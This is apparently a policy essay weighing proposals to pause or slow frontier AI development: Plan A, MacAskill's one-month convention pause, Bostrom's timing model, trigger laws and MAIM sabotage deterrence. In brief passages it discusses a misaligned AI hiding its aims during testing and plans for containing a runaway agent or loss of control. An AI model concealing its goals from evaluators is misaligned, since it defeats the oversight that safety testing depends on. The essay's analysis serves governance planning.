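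Plan A would publish the kind of research that MIRI's treaty would ban. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader objects that somebody might publish an algorithm that could produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another replies that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of such an algorithm, each could run it in secret. Both dangers are real, but secrecy looks better if small groups could use the algorithm, and openness looks better if it needs a large data centre that inspectors would find.

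The scenario also describes a stricter alternative, Plan S, in which all major countries ban AI research, and says it might even be better than Plan A. But a ban could be hard to enforce. *Plan A by AI 2040* argues that it would require intrusive surveillance, because the line between legitimate and forbidden research would be blurred.

Plan A's reliance on chips creates the "dry tinder" problem, because the chips would still be there if the deal collapsed. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* estimates how much they would speed up an intelligence explosion. In the scenario, computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The scenario's team estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

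The plan's safeguard is that each country can destroy the other's new data centres, but it might not dare to, because it would probably lose its own in return. In the critique, Davidson therefore leans towards limiting chips first and letting algorithms improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if this proved too risky, but would find it very hard to destroy chips that the economy already depended on.

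*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises the more basic objection that the plan explains how governments would see all AI computing but has no procedure for deciding what to allow. If the United States wanted to raise the ceiling and China didn't, the two would have to negotiate the treaty's most important decision after signing.

### A month at the threshold

MacAskill would wait for clearer signs of danger. In a note for Forethought that he calls work in progress, he suggests that the United States commit in advance to pausing frontier AI development for one month once a panel of leading experts declares that an intelligence explosion has begun. The panel would consider AI test scores, investment and economic statistics, but make its own judgement.

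During that month the United States would host an international convention. Any country that also verifiably paused could send delegates to draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, resources in space, the protection of democracy and the rights of digital minds. MacAskill expects the United States to keep the final say, much as it did when it wrote most of the United Nations Charter.

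The timing has to meet conditions that pull in opposite directions. The pause should start early enough that

- AI doesn't yet pose a serious risk of takeover or another catastrophe; and
- no country is so far ahead that the others have lost their leverage, such as the power to withhold essential equipment.

It should also start late enough that

- an intelligence explosion is clearly close, within the time that politicians normally plan for; and
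- AI is good enough to help the delegates think and negotiate.

There may be no moment that meets all four. If companies keep their best models for internal research, for example, the public evidence might become clear only after the leader had pulled far ahead. The right moment could also come very soon, and the panel is still only a proposal. At its recent rate of growth, Claude's share of Anthropic's research would in January 2027 reach 50%, the trigger that MacAskill and Moorhouse once suggested.

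### Bostrom's case for moving fast and pausing late

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made many people worry about AI, now argues for getting close to superintelligence quickly. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he takes a *person-affecting* view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view would also count the future generations that extinction would prevent, but he leaves that analysis for later work.

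Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, so that everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. If the only choice were between launching it now and never, someone who cared only about life expectancy should accept a risk of death of up to 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years, slightly more than the 40 they have now.

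In practice people can also wait. Safety research then makes the launch less dangerous, but some of them die in the meantime. Bostrom's simplest timing model has four inputs:

- **m0** is the yearly death rate before the launch, set at 1/40, or 2.5%.
- **m1** is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, set at 1/1,400, or about 0.07%.
- **p** is the probability that launching today would kill everyone.
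- **g** is the share of the remaining risk that safety research removes each year. The formula uses it in the form s = −ln(1−g).

The wait that gives people the longest expected lives is

t = (1/s) · ln[ p · (m0 + s) / (m0 − m1) ]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Suppose that safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. If the starting risk is 20%, the best wait is about eight months. If it is 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years, and if it is 5%, people should launch at once.

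In the first two cases the launch comes when the risk has fallen to about 18.6%. At that point another year of research would make the launch about two percentage points safer, but ordinary deaths during the year would cancel out the gain.

The short waits depend heavily on the model's death rate, which is too high for working out how long to wait. Bostrom writes that about 170,000 people die every day, which is roughly 0.8% of the world's population a year and less than a third of the model's 2.5%. In the model, people are equally likely to die at any age, whereas most real people who can expect to live for decades are unlikely to die soon. With the real death rate, and allowing for it to rise as today's population ages, the best wait for a starting risk of 20% is about ten years instead of eight months.

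Bostrom's recommendation to pause late comes from a more detailed version of the model. It assumes that safety research speeds up once AGI exists, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help them. In one scenario AGI is five years away, and research removes the remaining risk at these yearly rates:

| Period | Yearly rate of risk reduction | Share of the risk removed in the whole period |
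|---|---|---|
| The five years before AGI | 5% | 23% |
| The first 3.6 months with AGI | 70% | 30% |
| The following year | 25% | 25% |
| The five years after that | 5% | 23% |

Bostrom sums up his model's results as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that it is best to reach AGI quickly and then pause before launching it. One version of the model assumes that the first 16 months with AGI remove 48% of the risk, about twice as much as the five years before it. It also assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good, that people discount future benefits by 3% a year, and that they are mildly averse to risk. If the starting risk is 50%, the best choice is then to pause for about 16 months once AGI exists. If the starting risk is 20% and people could also bring AGI forward, the best choice is to have it at once and then pause for 16 months.

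Nobody has measured the burst of safety progress that the model assumes. It could be much smaller if a misaligned AI hid its aims during testing, as Kokotajlo fears. The launch is also less clear-cut than in the model, because a company can use an unreleased AGI to build its successor. The pause would therefore have to cover the company's own research too. Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself.

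The comparison between launching now and never launching also has a moral problem, because it treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people. By that reasoning, it would be acceptable to kill nearly everyone so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whom many people care about, and never mentions consent. Häggström thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

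### The case against any slowdown

Even people who reject Bostrom's model have to weigh the deaths that a delay might cause. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year slowdown. If earlier AI could have saved all of them, which is very optimistic, the slowdown would have to lower the risk of extinction by nearly 8 percentage points to save as many of the people alive today. On Lifland's estimates, Plan A would lower the risk of an AI takeover by several times that much, which is enough if most takeovers would end in extinction. But someone who puts the total risk of extinction at 5% should reject a ten-year delay on this test.

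*The standard case for delaying AI* describes the usual reply, that these deaths matter very little compared with preserving humanity's entire future. That reply works only for people who give future generations great weight. A one-month pause is easier to justify on any view, since by the same calculation lowering the risk by less than a tenth of a percentage point would be enough.

Another argument against slowing down is the race with China. Fisher, in *Liberty by Design*, warns that the United States will lose the race if it only regulates and slows AI. The warning is convincing against a halt by the United States alone, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up after about six months. It is weaker against a slowdown that both countries can verify, although even that could shift the balance of power. Davidson points out that under Plan A, China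 would nearly catch up in chips and see all the published algorithms, so the United States would have a smaller lead if the deal collapsed.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, would rather give more people access to the best models. In a June 2026 thread quoted by Willison (2026), he suggested that anyone who wants to slow recursive self-improvement should ask the company with the top-ranked model not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else gets access to it. He wrote that, by definition, the frontier would then not advance and no company would gain a dangerous advantage over the rest.

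Howard was criticising Anthropic, which used its best model for its own research while limiting how well the model would help others with theirs. Willison adds that Anthropic had planned to hide these limits from users, and that it dropped the policy after researchers protested.

Howard's rule might slow frontier development, but wouldn't stop it. A second company could use the leader's model to build a better one, the old leader could then use that model to move ahead again, and so on. Howard would rather open recursive self-improvement to as many people as possible than slow it down. Open access would make it harder for one company to gain too much power. It would also make any later pause much harder, because governments would have to stop far more developers, each with a smaller lead.

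### What governments would gain by waiting

The proposals differ in when the slowdown starts and in what has to go right.

| Proposal | When the slowdown starts | How long it lasts | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | As soon as governments agree | Potentially decades | Agreement before the danger is obvious |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | About a year before full automation | About a decade | A deal that survives several changes of government |
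| MacAskill | When experts declare that an intelligence explosion has begun | One month, unless delegates extend it | Experts who recognise the moment in time |
| Bostrom | Once AGI exists | Usually months or a few years | Rivals who pause too, or are far behind |

A government that waits can see how quickly AI is improving and what kinds of harm it does. MacAskill expects that clearer signs would also persuade more people, including the leaders of other countries. A later pause might also achieve more, because researchers would have better AI to help them.

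Bostrom's assumptions allow a rough estimate of what this help is worth. Suppose a government can pause only once, for a year. At the faster rate in Bostrom's scenario, research before AGI removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, so an early pause would remove 10%. A pause in the first year after AGI arrives would remove about 43%. On these figures, waiting is better if the government has at least a one in four chance of pausing at the right time. But if research is no faster after AGI arrives, waiting adds no safety and creates a risk of pausing at the wrong time or not at all.

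Scher and colleagues doubt that AI would help with alignment soon enough. They think a sufficiently cautious developer might succeed in using AI to solve alignment within a few years, but call the attempt "an irresponsible gamble". The first AI systems able to help might not be good enough to solve the problem, and more capable ones might not be trustworthy. Kokotajlo is more hopeful, and finds it plausible that a billion aligned, human-level AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, could solve alignment in a few years. On either view, MacAskill's one-month pause could be long enough to start negotiations, but hardly long enough to make the next models safe.

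### How they could miss the moment

MacAskill accepts that his plan for a convention works only if the acceleration takes several months or a few years. A two-week acceleration could be over before the delegates met, and ordinary politics could handle one that took decades, though the convention would do little harm in that case.

Suppose AI progress is already ten times as fast as it used to be, the panel takes a month to agree, and the delegates need another month to assemble. Before the pause begins, AI will have made 20 months' worth of progress at the old pace. Governments could halve that by agreeing in advance that the pause starts as soon as the panel decides. They couldn't do much about the panel's delay, because experts may disagree about whether a company has crossed the threshold, and outsiders may not see its best models.

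Amodei's waiting period after each new model avoids this problem because nobody has to declare that an intelligence explosion has begun. But it would not give governments a month when everyone had stopped.

If rivals don't join a pause, it must also be shorter than the lead of whoever pauses. The United States leads China by perhaps four to six months, so it could take MacAskill's one-month pause and stay ahead. A single company might lose its lead, because the leading companies are so close together. Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive when the leading developer uses up its own lead, as in Greenblatt's Plan C, because such a pause needs no regulator and ends when a rival catches up. But the best pause in Bostrom's model is often 16 months, which is much longer than any current lead.

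A pause of that length would need China to stop too, and each country would have to verify that the other had stopped. Bostrom suggests that both could suspend large training runs for a limited time while inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle. Someone would have to develop the inspection methods and negotiate access years in advance. A long pause at the last moment therefore needs much of the same preparation as an early one.

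### When an early attempt fails

An early halt mainly lacks support. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist, and suggest starting with measures that build trust and transparency. *AI 2040* doesn't expect Plan A to happen either.

Even with enough support, governments might act too soon. Bostrom warns that people may decide an early pause was pointless and refuse another when it would help more. They could reach the same conclusion after a pause that worked, because they would see the lost benefits but not the disaster it prevented.

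A badly designed pause could do more lasting damage. If it exempted national security, research might move to the military, where it would get less outside scrutiny. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that an ineffective pause can also use up a country's political will and its lead. It still describes a simple slowdown as probably better than none, but a well-managed one as much more promising.

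Pausing too early is usually easier to correct than waiting too long, because a government can lift restrictions but might not be able to regain control of AI. That advantage depends on governments being willing to lift them. Bostrom worries that a short moratorium could become a permanent ban. The MIRI treaty's suggested conditions for ending the halt include a record of solving alignment problems over several years and wide agreement that the methods would work for superintelligence. Those conditions are sensible if the danger is as great as MIRI believes, but researchers who can't build more advanced AI may never be able to show they have met them.

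## How to prepare when the date is unknown

Any plan for a pause depends on a guess about when AI will reach the threshold, and forecasts for AI research alone span about five years. Governments and campaigners still have to choose what to work on now.

### Why one date is not enough

Suppose a forecaster's median date for crossing the threshold is the end of 2030, and negotiators aim to have a treaty in force by then. Even if the forecaster's probabilities are right, the treaty has a 50% chance of being late. Negotiators who want a 90% chance of being on time have to aim for the date by which the forecaster sees only a 10% chance that the threshold will have been crossed, which may be several years earlier.

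In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody should settle on a narrow range of dates while well-informed people disagree so much. Doing so means assuming that equally informed people who disagree are almost certainly wrong, when they are right about half the time. Ord's median estimate for AI that could take over the world and at least double the pace of science is 2038, but he told Robert Wiblin in a July 2026 interview that he couldn't rule out such AI arriving within nine months. He wants governments to hedge against an early date while starting on institutions and treaties that may take many years.

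### A treaty or a law

The best policy to work on can depend on how likely an early threshold is. A campaign group might be choosing between a treaty and a national law that takes effect when AI meets some trigger. The treaty is worth 10 if the threshold comes late and nothing if it comes early, because it won't be ready. The law is worth 4 either way. If p is the chance of an early threshold, the treaty is worth 10 × (1 − p) on average. That equals 4 when p is 60%, so the law is the better choice above 60% and the treaty is better below it.

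A group that planned only for the likelier date would sometimes choose badly. At a 55% chance of an early threshold it would pick the law, although the treaty is worth more on average (4.5 points against 4). Minimising the largest possible regret can also mislead the group. It would give up 4 points by choosing the treaty if the threshold came early, and 6 by choosing the law if it came late. It would therefore choose the treaty even at a 90% chance of an early threshold, when the treaty is worth only 1 point on average and the law is still worth 4. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists minimising regret instead of maximising impact among the common mistakes.

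The group could also split its effort equally. Whether that helps depends on how much half an effort achieves.

| Chance of an early threshold | Treaty only | Law only | Split, if half the effort achieves 30% of the value | Split, if it achieves 50% | Split, if it achieves 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7 | 4 | 3.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |
| 50% | 5 | 4 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 6.3 |
| 70% | 3 | 4 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.9 |

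If half the effort achieves half the value, splitting the effort is never better than the best single choice. If the first half of the effort achieves most of the value, splitting is best for any chance between about 7% and 83%, so the group hardly needs a forecast. Both patterns occur in politics. The first few experts who help draft a text add a great deal, but a treaty that one of two rival powers refuses to sign may be worth nothing.

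The example treats the 4 and the 10 as known. In practice, the group would have to multiply the value of a treaty by the chance that its work brings one about, and that chance may depend on the date. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) uses "leverage" for the expected impact of a strategy if a given forecast is right, and recommends weighing it alongside the forecast's probability. It also argues that it isn't obvious that effort achieves more if the date is early.

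The example also leaves out the order of the work. If a group passes a law in 2028 and finds that the threshold is still far off, it can then turn to the treaty, but if it spends those years on the treaty, it may learn too late that it needed the law. However, negotiators need years to build trust, and a group that always deals with the nearest danger first may never start on a treaty.

### Preparations that are useful on most dates

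Chan and colleagues, who include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, recommend three priorities for governments. Governments can pursue all three without knowing the date, but each depends on things that must be in place before the threshold is reached.

*Access to information.* Governments need to know how much research AI is doing inside the companies, but current reporting rules mostly don't reveal this. Chan and colleagues suggest standard reports, public funding for independent measurement, and outside evaluation of AI systems before a company uses them internally. They also want figures on how companies divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI, which would improve the estimates of r.

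Before the threshold, a government needs the legal power to demand this information and enough experts to interpret it. It also needs records of how fast AI improved in earlier years. METR could measure the acceleration at Anthropic because it had test scores going back to 2024. A regulator that started collecting data during an acceleration would have no earlier data to compare it with. If no acceleration comes, the same records would help show that strict rules are unnecessary.

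To pace or halt automated research, Chan and colleagues suggest setting conditions for continuing it, such as adequate monitoring or a limit on how fast capabilities may increase. Companies might have to test some systems on networks with no outside connection. Governments could arrange with data centre operators to pause particular research jobs while everything else keeps running.

If an official calls a data centre at night and orders a pause in AI research, the operator has to know whether the official has the authority, which of thousands of jobs are AI research, and how to stop them without cutting off a hospital's service. Somebody has to settle these questions and test the answers beforehand. An international pause would also need ways to check compliance in other countries. The same procedures and checks would help contain a runaway agent even if AI never reaches the threshold.

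Governments can prepare by making their institutions faster and more resilient. Officials need both permission to use good AI systems and practice with them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends building AI tools for negotiation and decision-making now, so that they are widely used by the time an intelligence explosion is under way. Chan and colleagues also recommend defences against misuse, such as medical countermeasures for engineered viruses, and safeguards on the government's own AI, such as a requirement that it obey the law. Legal and physical safeguards can take years to set up.

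This third priority, resilience, depends least on the date and also appeals to people who doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen, such as Kapoor and colleagues. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that countries compete over the benefits of AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that handles accidents well could then gain an advantage over a faster but more careless rival. But resilience alone wouldn't slow AI research or keep people in control of it.

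### Laws that wait for a trigger

A trigger law makes the date less important because legislators agree on the rules now, and the rules take effect only when a specified condition is met. American unemployment insurance has worked this way since 1970, so Congress doesn't have to predict the next recession or vote to extend benefits when it arrives. Under the current rules, jobless people in a state can receive up to 13 extra weeks of benefits once the share of insured workers claiming benefits averages at least 5% over 13 weeks and is at least a fifth higher than in the same weeks of the previous two years.

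The scheme also shows how a trigger can fail. After the 2008 financial crisis, unemployment stayed high for so long that it was no longer a fifth higher than in the previous two years. The extra weeks of benefits would have ended in many states while jobs were still scarce, so in December 2010 Congress let states compare with the previous three years instead. A law that restricted AI research whenever progress was twice as fast as in the previous two years would have the same fault, because the restrictions would lapse after two years at double speed even if progress had not slowed. Legislators could avoid this by keeping the restrictions in force until officials decide to lift them.

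Officials can measure unemployment far more easily than the automation of AI research. The offices that pay unemployment benefits can count the claims themselves, whereas a regulator would depend on AI companies for much of its evidence about automation. A trigger law therefore needs the access to information described above, or officials won't be able to tell when it applies.

An emergency plan covers what a law can't specify in advance. Chan and colleagues want plans for mass job losses, international crises and a loss of control over AI, and war games to practise them. After the accident at Three Mile Island, American regulators made nuclear plant operators prepare emergency plans with local authorities and rehearse them every two years. A similar drill for AI could reveal that a data centre's emergency contact had left the company, or that two agencies each expected the other to give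 the order.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Trigger laws work only inside a country. Without a treaty, a government could use threats to restrain a foreign rival. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a deterrence system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI.

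The argument for deterrence starts from the fear that a state with sole control of superintelligence could overpower all the others. Because the other states would not trust a promise to use it peacefully, they could respond with covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, write that these attacks are feasible because frontier data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, and security at most AI companies is lax. If every state expects such attacks to defeat its bid for sole control, none should attempt one.

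MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven conditions for such a threat to work, which come down to three requirements:

- There is a clear line that a state can't avoid crossing on the way to dominance, and its rivals can see when it does.
- The rivals are able and willing to carry out the threat.
- The state cares about the consequences, and they outweigh what it hopes to gain.

The proposed line is fully automated AI research, which is close to the threshold and so similarly hard to recognise. MIRI notes that a state could approach the line in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that chips and data centres, the easiest things to watch, may be poor guides to progress. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers with a model that owed much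 to better algorithms. A government might therefore attack a harmless cloud computing project or miss a real bid for dominance.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without an exact threshold. American generals have never specified which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has tested them by taking down the US power grid. But a company could automate its research without any visible change, while a blackout is obvious once it happens. They also say that most projections allow months or years between full automation and superintelligence, which would leave time to respond if somebody noticed when full automation began.

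Sabotage may also achieve too little. MIRI points out that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. A developer whose training run is sabotaged can resume from an earlier saved version. Hendrycks and Khoja quote critics at RAND who argue that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives up voluntarily or is attacked, so it might as well try. They answer that the threat would target only the most dangerous methods, and that a state which had to protect itself against sabotage would have less to spend on research. This is a reasonable argument that the threat would slow a rival down, but a weaker argument that the rival would stop.

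The most serious objection is that the threats could start a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the situation with a nuclear standoff, where a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than

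V* = (I + (1 − π) · D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate, D is the damage from a nuclear war, and I is the upfront cost. Suppose D is 100 and I is 1. If π is 90%, a prize of about 12 is enough to justify a strike. If π is 10%, the enemy could almost certainly hit back, so waiting is better unless the prize is above 910.

In the model's AI race, waiting isn't safe, because a state that falls behind loses almost everything if the leader succeeds and suffers the same catastrophe as the leader if the leader's AI escapes control. Hendrycks and Khoja would reply that MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds rather than retaliating afterwards. That answers the comparison with nuclear weapons, but it also requires states to attack early and on uncertain evidence. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General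 Intelligence* likewise finds that the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes an AI race less stable.

Hendrycks and Khoja think rivals would be tempted to sabotage each other in any race, so agreed warning steps and inspections could only reduce the danger. If they are right about the temptation, governments should discuss it now. However, inspections would require much of the same preparation as a treaty. MIRI would set the limit much earlier, at advanced chip production or the concentration of computing power. An earlier limit is easier to monitor but means giving up more of AI's benefits. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) instead propose making the United States resilient enough to withstand a rival's new AI-enabled weapons, so that it would have less reason to attack first, whatever the date.

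### The costs of a false alarm

Preparing for an early threshold can do harm if the threshold comes late. If campaigners warn of 2028 and nothing happens, people may ignore the next warning. Clark's estimate of more than 60% by the end of 2028 leaves up to a 40% chance that it won't have happened by then, but few people will remember that. Segerie, in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, suggests that safety advocates publicly record their predictions. This would earn them trust only if they were equally open about the ones that failed.

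Early rules may also suit the wrong technology. A commenter on Segerie's essay worries that advocates are promoting tests that won't work for AI systems that keep learning after release. Legislators could define the danger in law and let an agency update the tests, or they could make the law expire unless they renew it. But they would have to choose the expiry date without knowing when the threshold will come, and a law that lapses in 2030 is no help if AI research becomes fully automated in 2031.

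A government could also abuse its emergency powers, and belief in an imminent threshold makes this more likely. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes crisis exercises in which participants had to advise the US government after the development of an AGI. Participants who thought the first country to have AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

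Legislators can limit such powers most easily before anyone needs them. For example, they could require that a court review each order and that the order expire after 30 days unless Congress extends it. Both parties are more likely to accept such limits while neither knows who will be president when the powers are used.

If the threshold comes late, a trigger law has the smallest downside of these measures, because companies have few duties until AI meets the trigger. An immediate halt has a much larger downside, because it delays AI's benefits from the first day.

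### More research or more persuasion

People who want governments to prepare also disagree about what is delaying preparation. Segerie thinks too few people are talking to officials. He cites an estimate that American AI governance organisations have the equivalent of about 203 full-time researchers and 56 advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He would prefer equal numbers, or even three advocates for each researcher. With the same total staff, about 73 researchers would have to become advocates to reach equal numbers, and about 138 to reach three to one.

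Segerie's main evidence is that companies don't use the safety methods they already have. The organisation SaferAI gave Anthropic its highest rating for risk management, 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice from every competitor would score 59%. This supports Segerie's argument, since persuasion or enforcement could add 24 points without new ideas. But the argument has limits, because the remaining 41 points would have to come from practices that no company has adopted.

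Some research makes persuasion more effective by showing advocates which messages work. Without it, they might repeat an ineffective message for years. Another commenter, a professional policy advocate, describes a Social Change Lab experiment that tested how descriptions of eleven AI harms affected about 3,500 people's willingness to act. Descriptions of job losses, the harm people most often mention unprompted, were among the least effective. Reading about AI in warfare made people more worried about extinction than reading about extinction did.

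Segerie expects AI to take over much of the research but not the slow work of building agreement between people. *Which questions can't we punt?* similarly advises leaving a question to later AI if it can wait, after a low-effort first attempt in case it can't. Both points favour persuasion over research now, except for research that governments need before the threshold, such as how to verify a pause.

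In the autumn of 2026, there was no plan for a slowdown, and more meetings with officials would not have supplied one. This is evidence against a general shift away from research. Segerie's own list of useful research includes turning political will into specific requirements for companies, and in the United States such work may now be scarcer than concern about AI.
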